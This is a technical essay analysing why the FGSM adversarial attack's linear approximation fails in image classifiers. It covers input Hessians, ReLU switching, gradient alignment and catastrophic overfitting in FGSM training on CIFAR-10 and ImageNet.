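Dimension alone is a poor guide to how well FGSM will work on a dataset. If L were the same on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the bound at a corner would be twelve times as large on ImageNet at 4/255 as on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no catastrophic overfitting when they trained with FGSM on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, while their FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 left the network with no robustness. The experiments also differed in architecture and training schedule, and each ImageNet setting used only one random seed, so this is not a controlled test of dimension. But it suggests that a larger d need not make the loss less linear in practice.

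The value of L also depends on how the network is built. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write out the input Hessian for the output of a two-layer network:

H = W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where W₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers, σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A more sharply curved activation function feeds directly into H. They then trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially with four smooth activation functions and found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was greater for the functions with higher curvature.

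### A smaller bound and a smaller error

Andriushchenko and Flammarion infer from the second-order expansion that a smaller ‖δ‖₂² implies a smaller linearisation error. The expansion does show that a smaller ‖δ‖₂² lowers the bound on the error, but the error itself is half the product of the squared length of δ and the curvature along δ, δᵀHδ/‖δ‖₂², which can be anywhere between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. A shorter perturbation in a different direction may have higher curvature along it, so its error is not necessarily smaller.

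Two quadratic losses in four coordinates show the difference. One has H = I, the identity matrix, and the other has H = 11ᵀ, the matrix whose sixteen entries are all 1. Both matrices have a trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of 4. The linearisation error is ½δᵀHδ, which is half the squared length of δ for the identity matrix and half the square of the sum of the four changes for the all-ones matrix.

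| Perturbation | ‖δ‖₂² | δᵀHδ for H = I | δᵀHδ for H = 11ᵀ | Most that the bound allows for H = 11ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε(1, 1, 1, 1) | 4ε² | 4ε² | 16ε² | 16ε² |
| ε(1, 1, −1, −1) | 4ε² | 4ε² | 0 | 16ε² |
| ε(1, 1, 0, 0) | 2ε² | 2ε² | 4ε² | 8ε² |

The inference holds exactly for the identity matrix because every direction has the same curvature. For the all-ones matrix, it fails between the last two rows. The perturbation ε(1, 1, 0, 0) is shorter than ε(1, 1, −1, −1) and its bound is half as large, but its error is 2ε², while the longer one's is zero. The longer perturbation has no error because its two increases and two decreases cancel, and setting the decreases to zero removes that cancellation.

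A Hessian like the all-ones matrix arises in linear regression with a squared loss, an example that Ma and colleagues work through. The Hessian there is wwᵀ, and a step of ε along the sign of each weight adds a second-order term of (ε²/2)‖w‖₁². If the weights all have the same size, ‖w‖₁² is d times ‖w‖₂², and the step reaches the bound exactly. A corner with random signs adds (ε²/2)‖w‖₂² on average, which is d times less.

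The inference is much safer when the direction stays the same and only the length changes. Multiplying δ by a factor c between 0 and 1 multiplies the second-order term by c², so halving an FGSM step quarters the error as long as that term dominates. Even then, a shorter step can have a larger error if the loss first steepens and then levels off. For example, if φ(t) = t + t² − t³ along some line, the linear prediction is t and the error is t² − t³. The error rises to 0.148 at two thirds of the full step, then falls to zero at the full step.

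*Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods* (Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues, 2024) measures the curvature between two points without second derivatives, by dividing the linearisation error by half the squared distance between them. The result can never exceed L and is often far below it. In the paper's logistic regressions, this and similar directional measures gave tighter guarantees for gradient descent than L did. The measure is useful here because anyone who has measured a linearisation error can compute it. If the curves in the coordinate-zeroing experiment fill their panels, the value at the FGSM corner is about 3.3 for the standard network and 0.09 for the PGD-trained one.

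We can estimate how loose the bound is in a large network from the vision transformer in the last section. Its PGD-trained version had an average Hessian norm of 0.75 at the original images. If L were 0.75 throughout the ball, the bound would allow an error of 14 at a corner. The published measurement compares losses at random points, and with a uniform mixing weight the same L would allow an average gap of about 1.5. The measured gap was 0.003, about 500 times smaller. As with the invented loss A, a random perturbation has very little of its length along the most strongly curved directions, so the largest eigenvalue has little effect on the error at a random point.

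A constant suited to the ℓ∞ norm can also bound the error. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) study sign steps in the training of a network's weights, but their algebra also applies to its input. They replace dL with a constant L∞, the largest ℓ1 norm that Hδ can have when no coordinate of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. A step of ±ε in every coordinate then has an error of at most L∞ε²/2. For a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, they show that L∞ is at most the trace divided by the diagonal's share of the matrix, where both are measured by summing the absolute values of their entries.

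This share can be anything from 1/d to 1, and it can differ between matrices with the same largest eigenvalue. A third loss, with H = diag(4, 0, 0, 0), curves only in the first pixel. Its largest eigenvalue is 4, the same as for the all-ones matrix, so the ℓ2 bound on δᵀHδ at a corner is 16ε². The actual value is 4ε² at every corner, so L∞ is 4. For the all-ones matrix, only a quarter of the total is on the diagonal, and L∞ is 16. However, computing L∞ exactly is NP-hard, like the maximisation it replaces.

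### What zeroing coordinates does to the error

The coordinate-zeroing experiment changes the perturbation's direction as well as its length, so the c² scaling rule does not apply. The derivation below starts from the definitions and gives the rule that applies here.

Start at a corner δ and keep each coordinate with probability p, independently of the others, setting the rest to zero. A diagonal term Hᵢᵢδᵢ² survives if coordinate i does, which has probability p. An off-diagonal term Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ survives only if both coordinates do, which has probability p². At a corner every δᵢ² equals ε², so the diagonal terms add up to ε² tr(H), where tr(H) is the trace. The expected value of the quadratic form is therefore

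p²δᵀHδ + p(1 − p)ε² tr(H),

while the expected squared length is pdε². The table above provides a check. For the all-ones matrix and the corner ε(1, 1, 1, 1), keeping half the coordinates gives an expected value of 5ε². Keeping exactly two of the four always gives 4ε². The discrepancy arises because independent draws sometimes keep three or four coordinates, and it is negligible when there are thousands.

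For a corner with random signs, the off-diagonal terms are positive as often as they are negative, so δᵀHδ averages ε² tr(H). Putting this into the formula leaves pε² tr(H), which is proportional to the squared length. The spread matters too, because the average can be near zero when large positive and negative errors cancel. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) restates the classical result that, with random signs, the variance of the quadratic form is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of H, here multiplied by ε⁴. After zeroing, each of those entries remains with probability p², so the variance is multiplied by p² and the standard deviation by p. The typical error of a random corner is then proportional to its squared length whether the average or the spread is larger, provided that the diagonal of H is not concentrated in a few pixels.

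The error depends on length differently at a corner whose off-diagonal terms add up. Let R be the ratio of δᵀHδ at the full corner to ε² tr(H), the average of δᵀHδ over random corners. When R is large, the p² term dominates, and the error is nearly proportional to the fourth power of the length. The table gives the formula's results for CIFAR-10 at three values of R. The largest, 3,072, is the value of R when H is the all-ones matrix and every coordinate of δ has the same sign.

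| Share of coordinates kept | ℓ2 norm | Error at R = 1 | Error at R = 10 | Error at R = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.74 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 1.23 | 50% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| 1/4 | 0.87 | 25% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1/16 | 0.43 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The error at random corners should therefore follow a parabola when plotted against ℓ2 norm. The curve for a corner with a large R should stay flat for longer and then rise more steeply. The difference is easiest to see on logarithmic axes, where the parabola becomes a straight line of slope 2 and the other curve has a slope near 4, falling towards 2 for the shortest perturbations. The larger errors at FGSM corners would be expected if the gradient's signs tend to make the off-diagonal terms add up, and measuring the slopes would show how much of the extra error this explains.

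R can also be below 1. For the corner ε(1, 1, −1, −1) and the all-ones matrix, R is zero and the formula reduces to 4p(1 − p)ε². This expected value is zero when all the coordinates are present, rises to ε² when half of them remain, and falls back to zero as the rest are zeroed. A zeroing curve of this kind would rise and then fall with length, whereas the bound suggests a continued rise for the longest perturbations.

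This assumes that the Hessian exists and stays roughly constant across the ball, which is at best approximately true for ReLU networks. It also assumes that the experimenter drops coordinates at random rather than by gradient size. The formula averages signed values, so if the loss curves upwards for some images and downwards for others, the average absolute error will be larger than the formula predicts.

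The assumption of a constant Hessian is most likely to fail in a confident standard network. In the example where the score falls from 10 to −5, halving every coordinate of the perturbation reduces the error from 5.006 to 0.079, a factor of 64 instead of the 4 that a constant Hessian predicts. A steep zeroing curve could then come from the bend in the cross-entropy loss rather than from pairs of pixels. When the loss is quadratic, shrinking all the coordinates equally, the control described in the last section, gives a slope of 2 in every direction, so a different slope would reveal this problem. The predicted slopes are more likely to appear in the PGD-trained network, because its errors are small and its loss is less likely to pass through such a bend inside the ball.

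## Why is the error larger for FGSM than for random perturbations?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found larger errors at FGSM corners than at random corners of the same length, but did not explain the difference. The likely reason is that the gradient tends to point in the directions where the loss curves most. The thousands of small pixel changes in an FGSM step add up along the gradient, while in a random corner most of them cancel. This follows from algebra for a two-class classifier with a linear score, but the argument for deep networks also relies on measurements.

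### Two sources of error in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, the linearisation error comes from units that switch on or off between the original image and the perturbed one, and from the cross-entropy, which is a nonlinear function of the class scores. If no unit switches, the scores are exactly linear in the pixels, and only the cross-entropy contributes to the error.

These two contributions can be separated exactly. Write z for the scores, p for the predicted probabilities, and y for the label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the scores with respect to the image. The gradient of the cross-entropy L with respect to the scores is p − y, so the input gradient is g = Jᵀ(p − y). If the perturbation changes the scores by Δz, it follows from the definitions that

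ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩ = [L(z + Δz) − L(z) − ⟨p − y, Δz⟩] + ⟨p − y, Δz − Jδ⟩.

The part in square brackets is the error from the cross-entropy's curvature, given the actual score changes. The last term is the effect of errors in the linear prediction of the scores, and it is zero if no unit switches. When the network is very confident and correct, p is almost equal to y, so the last term is small unless those errors are enormous. Switching then matters mainly through its effect on Δz inside the brackets. An experimenter who repeats the coordinate-zeroing experiment can record both parts with little extra computation, because both require only the scores before and after the perturbation and the predicted change ⟨g, δ⟩.

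### The bend in the cross-entropy

Inside one linear piece of the network, the input Hessian of the loss is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived this formula to find out whether maps of the important pixels in an image should take curvature into account.

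The formula has a simple meaning. Let u = Jδ be the changes that δ makes to the scores. Multiplying out gives

δᵀHδ = Σ pₖuₖ² − (Σ pₖuₖ)²,

which is the variance of the score changes when each class counts in proportion to its probability. A perturbation that raises all the scores equally has no variance and meets no curvature. The curvature is large when a perturbation pushes apart the scores of classes that the network considers likely.

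A variance is never negative, so within one piece the loss never curves downwards, and the linear approximation never overestimates it. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) proves the corresponding result for the Hessian with respect to the scores. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, prove it for the input Hessian wherever that exists, and add that its rank is at most the number of classes. The rank is at most one less than that, because raising all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the loss curves in at most nine of the 3,072 perpendicular directions available in an image.

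The gradient always lies inside this nine-dimensional space, because any perturbation perpendicular to the space changes all the scores equally and so leaves the loss unchanged. A random corner has on average only 9/3,072 (0.3%) of its squared length in the space. This explains much of the difference between FGSM and random perturbations, and it holds for any ReLU network as long as the step stays in one linear piece.

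Curvature at the image itself depends heavily on the network's confidence. With two classes, the variance formula contains the factor p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and is only about 0.001 when the correct class has probability 0.999. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with eight different batch sizes, each time until the training loss was 0.001 or less. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was between 1.4 and 5.2 on training images and between 100 and 240 on test images, where accuracy was under 80%. The cross-entropy probably explains much of this difference.

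### Units that switch on or off

The formula for H leaves out the jumps in the loss's slope where units switch. Suppose one unit switches at distance t₁ along the line to the perturbed image and changes the slope by a. The switch adds no error before t₁. After that, it adds an error of a(t − t₁), which is proportional to the distance past the switch.

Many switches together can look like ordinary curvature. The table compares three invented cases in which the slope rises by a total of 1 over a full step. In the middle row, ten switches are spread evenly along the line, and each raises the slope by 0.1.

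| | Quarter of the step | Half | Three quarters | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch, at the halfway point | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Ten evenly spread switches | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.280 | 0.500 |
| Smooth loss with constant curvature | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.500 |

Ten switches are enough to follow the smooth curve to within 0.002, because the total error grows with the square of the distance, as the second-order term does. Doubling the distance doubles both the number of switches and the average distance over which each has been adding to the error. This is one way a ReLU network could show the pattern that Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected from a smooth loss.

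The error grows as the square of the distance only if the slope changes tend to have the same sign. If each switch is equally likely to raise or lower the slope, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical error grows only as the distance to the power 1.5. The direction of the perturbation could affect both how many units switch and whether their slope changes cancel.

A network with one hidden layer shows how FGSM could switch more units on or off. Suppose the gradient is the sum of contributions from n active units, with output weights of equal size and independent Gaussian input weights. A random corner shifts each unit's input up or down by about ε times the ℓ2 norm of the unit's weights. FGSM shifts it about √(2d/πn) times as far, because each unit contributes to the gradient whose signs FGSM follows. For a hundred units and a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 4.4. This estimate is derived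 from the definitions, and real weights are not independent, but it agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the line to an FGSM image typically crosses more linear pieces than a random line of the same length.

Some of these switches bend the loss downwards. When an active unit's output lowers the loss, FGSM usually pushes the unit's input down, which raises the loss until the unit switches off. After that, the unit no longer adds to the rise, but the linear approximation still assumes the same rate of increase and so predicts too large a rise. Cross-entropy alone can never cause this overestimate within one linear piece of the network. In the networks with masked gradients that Gomes studied, the loss rises sharply near the image and then drops, and the drop must come from a change in the scores' slopes.

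Switching also limits what follows from the theorem of Yao and colleagues. They conclude that the search for an adversarial perturbation is "saddle-free" almost everywhere, since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues where it exists. But a function can bend downwards even if its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, −max(h, 0) bends downwards at h = 0, and a unit that lowers the loss has this form.

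Andriushchenko and Flammarion give an extreme example of switching in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255. After catastrophic overfitting, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. Most of this filter's units were off on an unperturbed image, but uniform random noise of the permitted size turned nearly half of them on.

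Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at the image and at a random point of the ball around it. It was 0.08 in this network, so the two gradients were almost perpendicular. Setting the one filter to zero brought it back to 0.71, about what it had been before the overfitting. With only two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy can change the gradient's length but not its direction, so a fall in gradient alignment would be a sign of switching. With ten classes, the curvature can also change the direction, but the recovery after removing one filter still suggests switching.

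In this network, the linear approximation fails even for random noise. Switching can therefore produce large errors when the perturbation is not in the FGSM direction, and the gap in error between FGSM and random corners may vary between networks.

### The two-class case

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Let p be the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇m and, within one linear piece, the Hessian is

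H = p(1 − p) ∇m∇mᵀ.

This is the logistic classifier's Hessian from the previous section, with ∇m in place of the weights. Its only direction of curvature is parallel to the gradient. The second-order term therefore depends on the same norms as in that section's linear regression example. At the FGSM corner, δᵀHδ is p(1 − p)ε²‖∇m‖₁², while at a random corner it averages p(1 − p)ε²‖∇m‖₂².

The ratio between the two is ‖∇m‖₁²/‖∇m‖₂², known as the participation ratio. It is effectively a count of the coordinates that contribute to the gradient. If k coordinates have entries of equal magnitude and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, and it always lies between 1 and d. For a gradient with independent Gaussian entries, it is about 2d/π, which is 1,956 for CIFAR-10. In the two-class case, the ratio R from the previous section equals the participation ratio for an FGSM corner.

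The table shows the size of the effect for a hypothetical logistic classifier on CIFAR-10 images. Its margin is linear in the image, with weights w that have Gaussian entries and an ℓ2 norm of 1. The margin at the original image is 2, so the correct class has a probability of 0.88, and ε is 8/255. All the values in the table follow from the definitions.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | Change in margin | Predicted rise in loss | True rise | Error |
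|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM corner | 1.74 | −1.387 | 0.165 | 0.306 | 0.141 |
| FGSM, every coordinate divided by √2 | 1.23 | −0.981 | 0.117 | 0.181 | 0.064 |
| FGSM, random half of the coordinates zeroed | 1.23 | −0.694 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.030 |
| Random corner (typical) | 1.74 | ±0.031 | ±0.004 | ±0.004 | 0.00005 |

The FGSM error is 85% of the predicted gain and about 2,700 times the random corner's error, which is negligible. This factor is larger than the participation ratio of 1,956 because the participation ratio compares only the second-order terms. The second-order term accounts for 0.101 of the FGSM error. The remaining 0.040 arises because the curvature of the cross-entropy grows as the margin falls from 2 towards 0.

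The perturbations in the two middle rows have the same ℓ2 norm and take their signs from the same FGSM corner, but one error is twice the other. The error depends on the margin, and dividing every coordinate by √2 leaves 71% of the change in margin, while zeroing half the coordinates leaves 50%. In this classifier, the ℓ2 norm affects the error only through the size of the step along a single direction.

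The gap between FGSM and random perturbations is much smaller if the network relies mainly on a few pixels. With a participation ratio of 20, the second-order term would be only 20 times as large at the FGSM corner as at a random corner. Both corners would still have the same ℓ2 norm, provided that no entry of the gradient is exactly zero.

### More than two classes

When there are more classes, the loss can curve in directions other than the gradient, and random corners pick up some of this extra curvature. But FGSM cannot avoid the curvature along the gradient. The predicted gain ⟨g, δ⟩ equals the probability-weighted average of the score changes minus the change in the correct class's score. If the correct class moves far from the average, the variance of the score changes has to be large. Writing p_y for the probability of the correct class, this gives the inequality

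δᵀHδ ≥ p_y/(1 − p_y) · ⟨g, δ⟩²,

with equality when there are two classes. The inequality is worked out here from the variance formula, and it holds for any perturbation and any number of classes inside one linear piece. FGSM makes ⟨g, δ⟩ as large as the ball allows, so it also makes the guaranteed amount of curvature as large as possible. In the logistic example, the factor p_y/(1 − p_y) is 7.4, and half of 7.4 × 0.165² gives the second-order term of 0.101.

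Singla and colleagues prove a stronger result for confident predictions with many classes. As the number of classes grows and the total probability of the wrong classes goes to zero, the Hessian approaches a rank-one matrix whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. Their proof assumes that all wrong classes have the same small probability q. With c classes, the middle matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about cq in the gradient's direction and c − 2 eigenvalues of about q.

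The other directions can still matter for random corners, because the average second-order term there depends on the trace, which adds up the eigenvalues without squaring them. The proof measures the size of a matrix by its squared eigenvalues, so the largest one dominates. With ten classes, the gradient's direction contributes 10q to the trace of the middle matrix, and the other eight together contribute 8q. With a thousand classes, these two contributions are almost equal.

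The next table converts these shares into ratios between FGSM and random corners. It assumes a gradient with Gaussian entries at CIFAR-10's input dimension. For ten classes, it also assumes that the gradients of the scores are perpendicular to each other and equally long.

| Prediction | Share of the trace along the gradient | Second-order term for FGSM, relative to a random corner |
|---|---|---|
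| Two classes, any confidence | 100% | 1,956 |
| Ten classes, confident, wrong classes equally likely | 56% | about 1,090 |
| Ten classes, all equally likely | 11% | about 220 |

Singla and colleagues leave open what happens with few classes or low confidence. The table gives a partial answer under its own assumptions. With two classes, the Hessian has rank one at any confidence. With ten, low confidence spreads the curvature over nine directions, but the curvature is still far higher along the FGSM perturbation than along a perturbation to a random corner of the ℓ∞ ball.

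This can happen even if the gradient is not the most curved direction. Suppose only 1% of the trace lies along the gradient and the rest is spread over directions unrelated to it. The second-order term would still be about 20 times as large for FGSM as for a random corner, because the FGSM perturbation has almost 2,000 times as much of its squared length along the gradient.

Singla and colleagues also tested their theorem on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50. Maps of important pixels that included the Hessian closely matched maps that used only the gradient when the network was confident, but differed when it was not. This fits the theorem, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Their method computes the second-order map as (2λI − H)⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, g is the gradient, and λ is half of H's largest eigenvalue plus a fixed constant. If the network is confident about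 an image and H is small, the map would be almost the same whatever the directions of H's eigenvectors.

### Measurements in deep networks

The results for two or more classes are proven only for a step that stays within one linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts show that real FGSM steps leave the piece they start in, so we have to measure whether the gradient still points in a highly curved direction at the scale of the ball.

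Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues made the main measurements in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They generated these examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

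To measure curvature, they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away in a direction v:

Hv ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x))/h.

The finite h is deliberate, because the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere and so contains no information about units that switch on or off nearby. A finite step captures both these switches and the curvature of the cross-entropy. The resulting eigenvalues describe the loss over a small neighbourhood and can be negative, unlike those of the loss's exact Hessian inside one linear piece.

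A plot of all 3,072 eigenvalues, averaged over 100 random test images, shows that only a few were large and that adversarial fine-tuning reduced them strongly on both datasets. The published evidence doesn't include a table of the eigenvalues.

They report that, over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. For two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the typical value is about 0.02. Squaring the averages shows that, on average, at least 18% of the gradient's squared length lay along the most curved direction before fine-tuning and at least 81% after, compared with 0.03% for a random direction.

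These values need an adjustment because FGSM uses the signs of the gradient rather than the gradient itself. For a Gaussian gradient g, the cosine between g and sign(g) is 0.80. If taking signs only adds changes unrelated to the most curved direction, then the FGSM corner's squared length along that direction is, before fine-tuning, about 360 times that of a random corner, and after fine-tuning, about 1,600 times. These are rough estimates from the published averages, and they cover only one eigenvector.

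The increase in the cosine from 0.43 to 0.90 also suggests where the curvature comes from. When a prediction is confident and its score gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the cross-entropy alone makes the gradient almost parallel to the most curved direction. For example, if three wrong classes share the remaining probability in the proportions 60:30:10, the cosine is 0.997. The much lower cosine of 0.43 would make sense if units that switch near the image contribute much of the curvature in an ordinary network. After fine-tuning, the network is closer to the case where the cross-entropy causes most of the curvature. This inference is tentative, because correlated score gradients or unconfident images could also lower the cosine.

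Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted the loss on the plane through the image spanned by the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary and a random direction. The original network's loss curved strongly in certain directions, while the fine-tuned network's loss was smooth and close to linear. The accuracies under attack at ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the plots.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
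|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The original network classifies 38% of images correctly under FGSM, but almost none under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, its accuracies under the two attacks differ by only about four percentage points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the fine-tuned network's lower curvature, since an attacker has little need to recompute the gradient when it hardly changes. The accuracies support this explanation but measure the linearisation error only indirectly.

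The same paper reports that fine-tuning the network with a penalty on how much the gradient changes along the FGSM direction also lowered an estimate of the total curvature from 100 random directions. This is further evidence that the curvature is concentrated, since the drop would be surprising if the FGSM direction were unrelated to the main curvature. But the penalty changes the weights, so it may also have flattened directions that previously had little to do with the gradient.

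None of this shows that the ratio is in the thousands for real networks. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plots, the error of random corners visibly rises with length on the same axes as the FGSM error. If it were a thousand times smaller than the FGSM error, its curve would look flat, so the ratio in their networks was probably much lower. Curvature outside the gradient's direction and units that switch under random noise would both reduce the ratio.

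### Evidence from decision boundaries

Several studies have examined the shape of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. This shape depends only on the scores, so any curvature in it cannot come from the cross-entropy. In the logistic example, the boundary is flat even though the linear approximation of the loss has a large error. These studies therefore test whether the network's own nonlinearity is also stronger in the directions that attacks use.

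*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) summarises earlier work which found that the decision boundary was nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. DeepFool perturbations had relatively large components in those few directions, which were largely the same for different images.

Jetley and colleagues then moved images along these shared directions. Steps along the most positively curved direction for a class pushed images of other classes into that class, and larger steps moved more of them. Steps along directions in which the boundary was flat had little effect on the class.

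However, they also observed that the class score was often roughly symmetrical about some point along a strongly curved direction, so that adding or subtracting the same pattern raised the score. For an image near that point, the score has almost no slope in that direction, so the gradient gives FGSM almost no information about it despite the high curvature. Strong curvature and a strong gradient can therefore occur in different directions, which is one reason to expect a cosine below 1 in deep networks.

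More recent measurements confirm the contrast between adversarial and random directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions per image. The decision boundary was notably more curved inside the space spanned by these adversarial directions than inside spaces spanned by random ones.

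They also found that adversarial training flattened the boundary more in adversarial spaces than in random ones. The training method affected the curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

Paiton and colleagues observed both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, so the convex picture from the cross-entropy formula describes only part of a trained network. However, they measured curvature in directions along the boundary, whereas the gradient of the score difference is perpendicular to it. They also chose their perturbations for a short ℓ2 length rather than for the ℓ∞ ball. Their results support the claim that networks curve more in the directions attacks find, but do not show how much of the linearisation error at an FGSM corner comes from that curvature.

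## What happens to the approximation when a network is trained on FGSM perturbations?

FGSM training lowers the loss at the corner of the ℓ∞ ball where the linear approximation is highest. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the ball, which is the aim, or by making the loss more nonlinear, so that the approximation is highest at a corner where the loss is low while other points in the ball remain harmful. Training often lowers the loss throughout the ball for many epochs and then, within a few hundred weight updates, shifts to the nonlinear solution.

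### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment to track how good the approximation is during training. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. It is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball. Measuring it takes two gradients per image, while estimating γ, the worst error in the ball, requires searching the ball.

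The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length. In the earlier example of a two-class classifier whose score falls linearly from 10 to −5, the gradient grows about 22,000-fold along the way but keeps the same direction. Its alignment is therefore exactly 1, even though the linearisation error is 5.006.

Gradient alignment also samples only random points, which lie almost no distance from the input along the FGSM direction. The table shows how this affects the invented losses A and B and a new one, loss C. Loss A is a linear function plus s², where s is the distance moved towards the FGSM corner, and loss C is the same linear function minus 2s². The values follow from the losses' definitions, assuming a gradient with Gaussian entries and CIFAR-10's dimension.

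| | Worst error in the ball | True change in loss at the FGSM corner | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 3.02 | +9.02 | above 0.9999 |
| Loss B | 0.30 | +0.45 | 0.47 |
| Loss C | 6.05 | −0.05 | above 0.9999 |

Under loss C, the FGSM step fails to increase the loss. The loss is 1.49 higher halfway to the corner, but slightly below its starting value at the corner. The alignment does not reflect this failure. Loss B has the smallest error and the lowest alignment, because its gradient is so short that a small change to it can change its direction a lot.

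Trained networks seem better behaved than these examples. Throughout their experiments, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a very high correlation between gradient alignment and the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations, and that cosine does depend on the directions that attacks use. A sudden fall in alignment is therefore a good sign of trouble, but high alignment is weaker evidence that there is none.

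### The collapse of a ResNet-18

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and took their measurements on the test set. The alignment was 0.85 before training. Until the collapse around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. The alignment and the ratio of the two losses then both changed within one epoch.

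| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. The ratio of 1.05 before the collapse shows that errors in the approximation were not yet weakening the attack much. It doesn't show that the loss was linear, since FGSM can find the worst corner of a strongly curved loss if the gradient's signs stay the same.

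A sudden drop in alignment distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from the slow decline that is normal in adversarial training. The slow decline occurred during ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, and during FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where the networks stayed robust.

### One filter in a small network

The four-filter network from the previous section collapsed in the same way, and it is small enough to inspect. Its 3×3 filters feed directly into a fully connected output layer. It collapsed around epoch 6, when the loss under PGD grew tenfold while the loss under FGSM fell.

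The filter that had become an edge detector kept its direction until the end of training, but its weights and the output weights attached to it grew much larger than those of the other three filters. This one filter therefore contributed most of the input gradient. For a network with a single filter, Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive an exact formula for the alignment. When all the output weights have the same size, the formula reduces to

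c / √(ab),

where a is the share of units switched on by the original image, b is the share switched on by the noisy image, and c is the share switched on by both.

For the edge detector, a was small and b was nearly half. For example, if a is 1%, b is 50%, and noise turns units on regardless of their earlier state, then c is 0.5% and the cosine is 0.07, close to the measured 0.08. Almost all the units contributing to the gradient at the noisy image were off at the original, so the two gradients have little in common.

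When Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed this filter, alignment recovered, which is direct evidence that the filter was making the loss nonlinear. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. In a ResNet-18, Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most during the collapse and restored their earlier values. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage in a deep network seems to be spread across many layers.

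### Alignment before training

FGSM training starts well because a randomly initialised network has well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove this for a network with one convolutional layer of ReLU units. They assume that:

- the filter and output weights are independent Gaussian draws, and the biases are zero;
- the filters act on non-overlapping image patches z, whose pixels are uniform between 0 and 1;
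- the numbers of patches and filters both go to infinity.

The alignment is then at least the larger of 0.5 and

1 − √2 · (E[exp(−⟨w/‖w‖₂, z⟩²/ε²)])^½,

where E is the average over filters w and patches z.

The bound of 0.5 holds however large ε is. With independent random weights, the contributions of different filters to the product of the two gradients average out. The alignment then equals the probability that a unit switched on by the original image is still on after the noise, with longer filters counting for more. The noise is as likely to raise a unit's input as to lower it, so a unit that is on stays on at least half the time.

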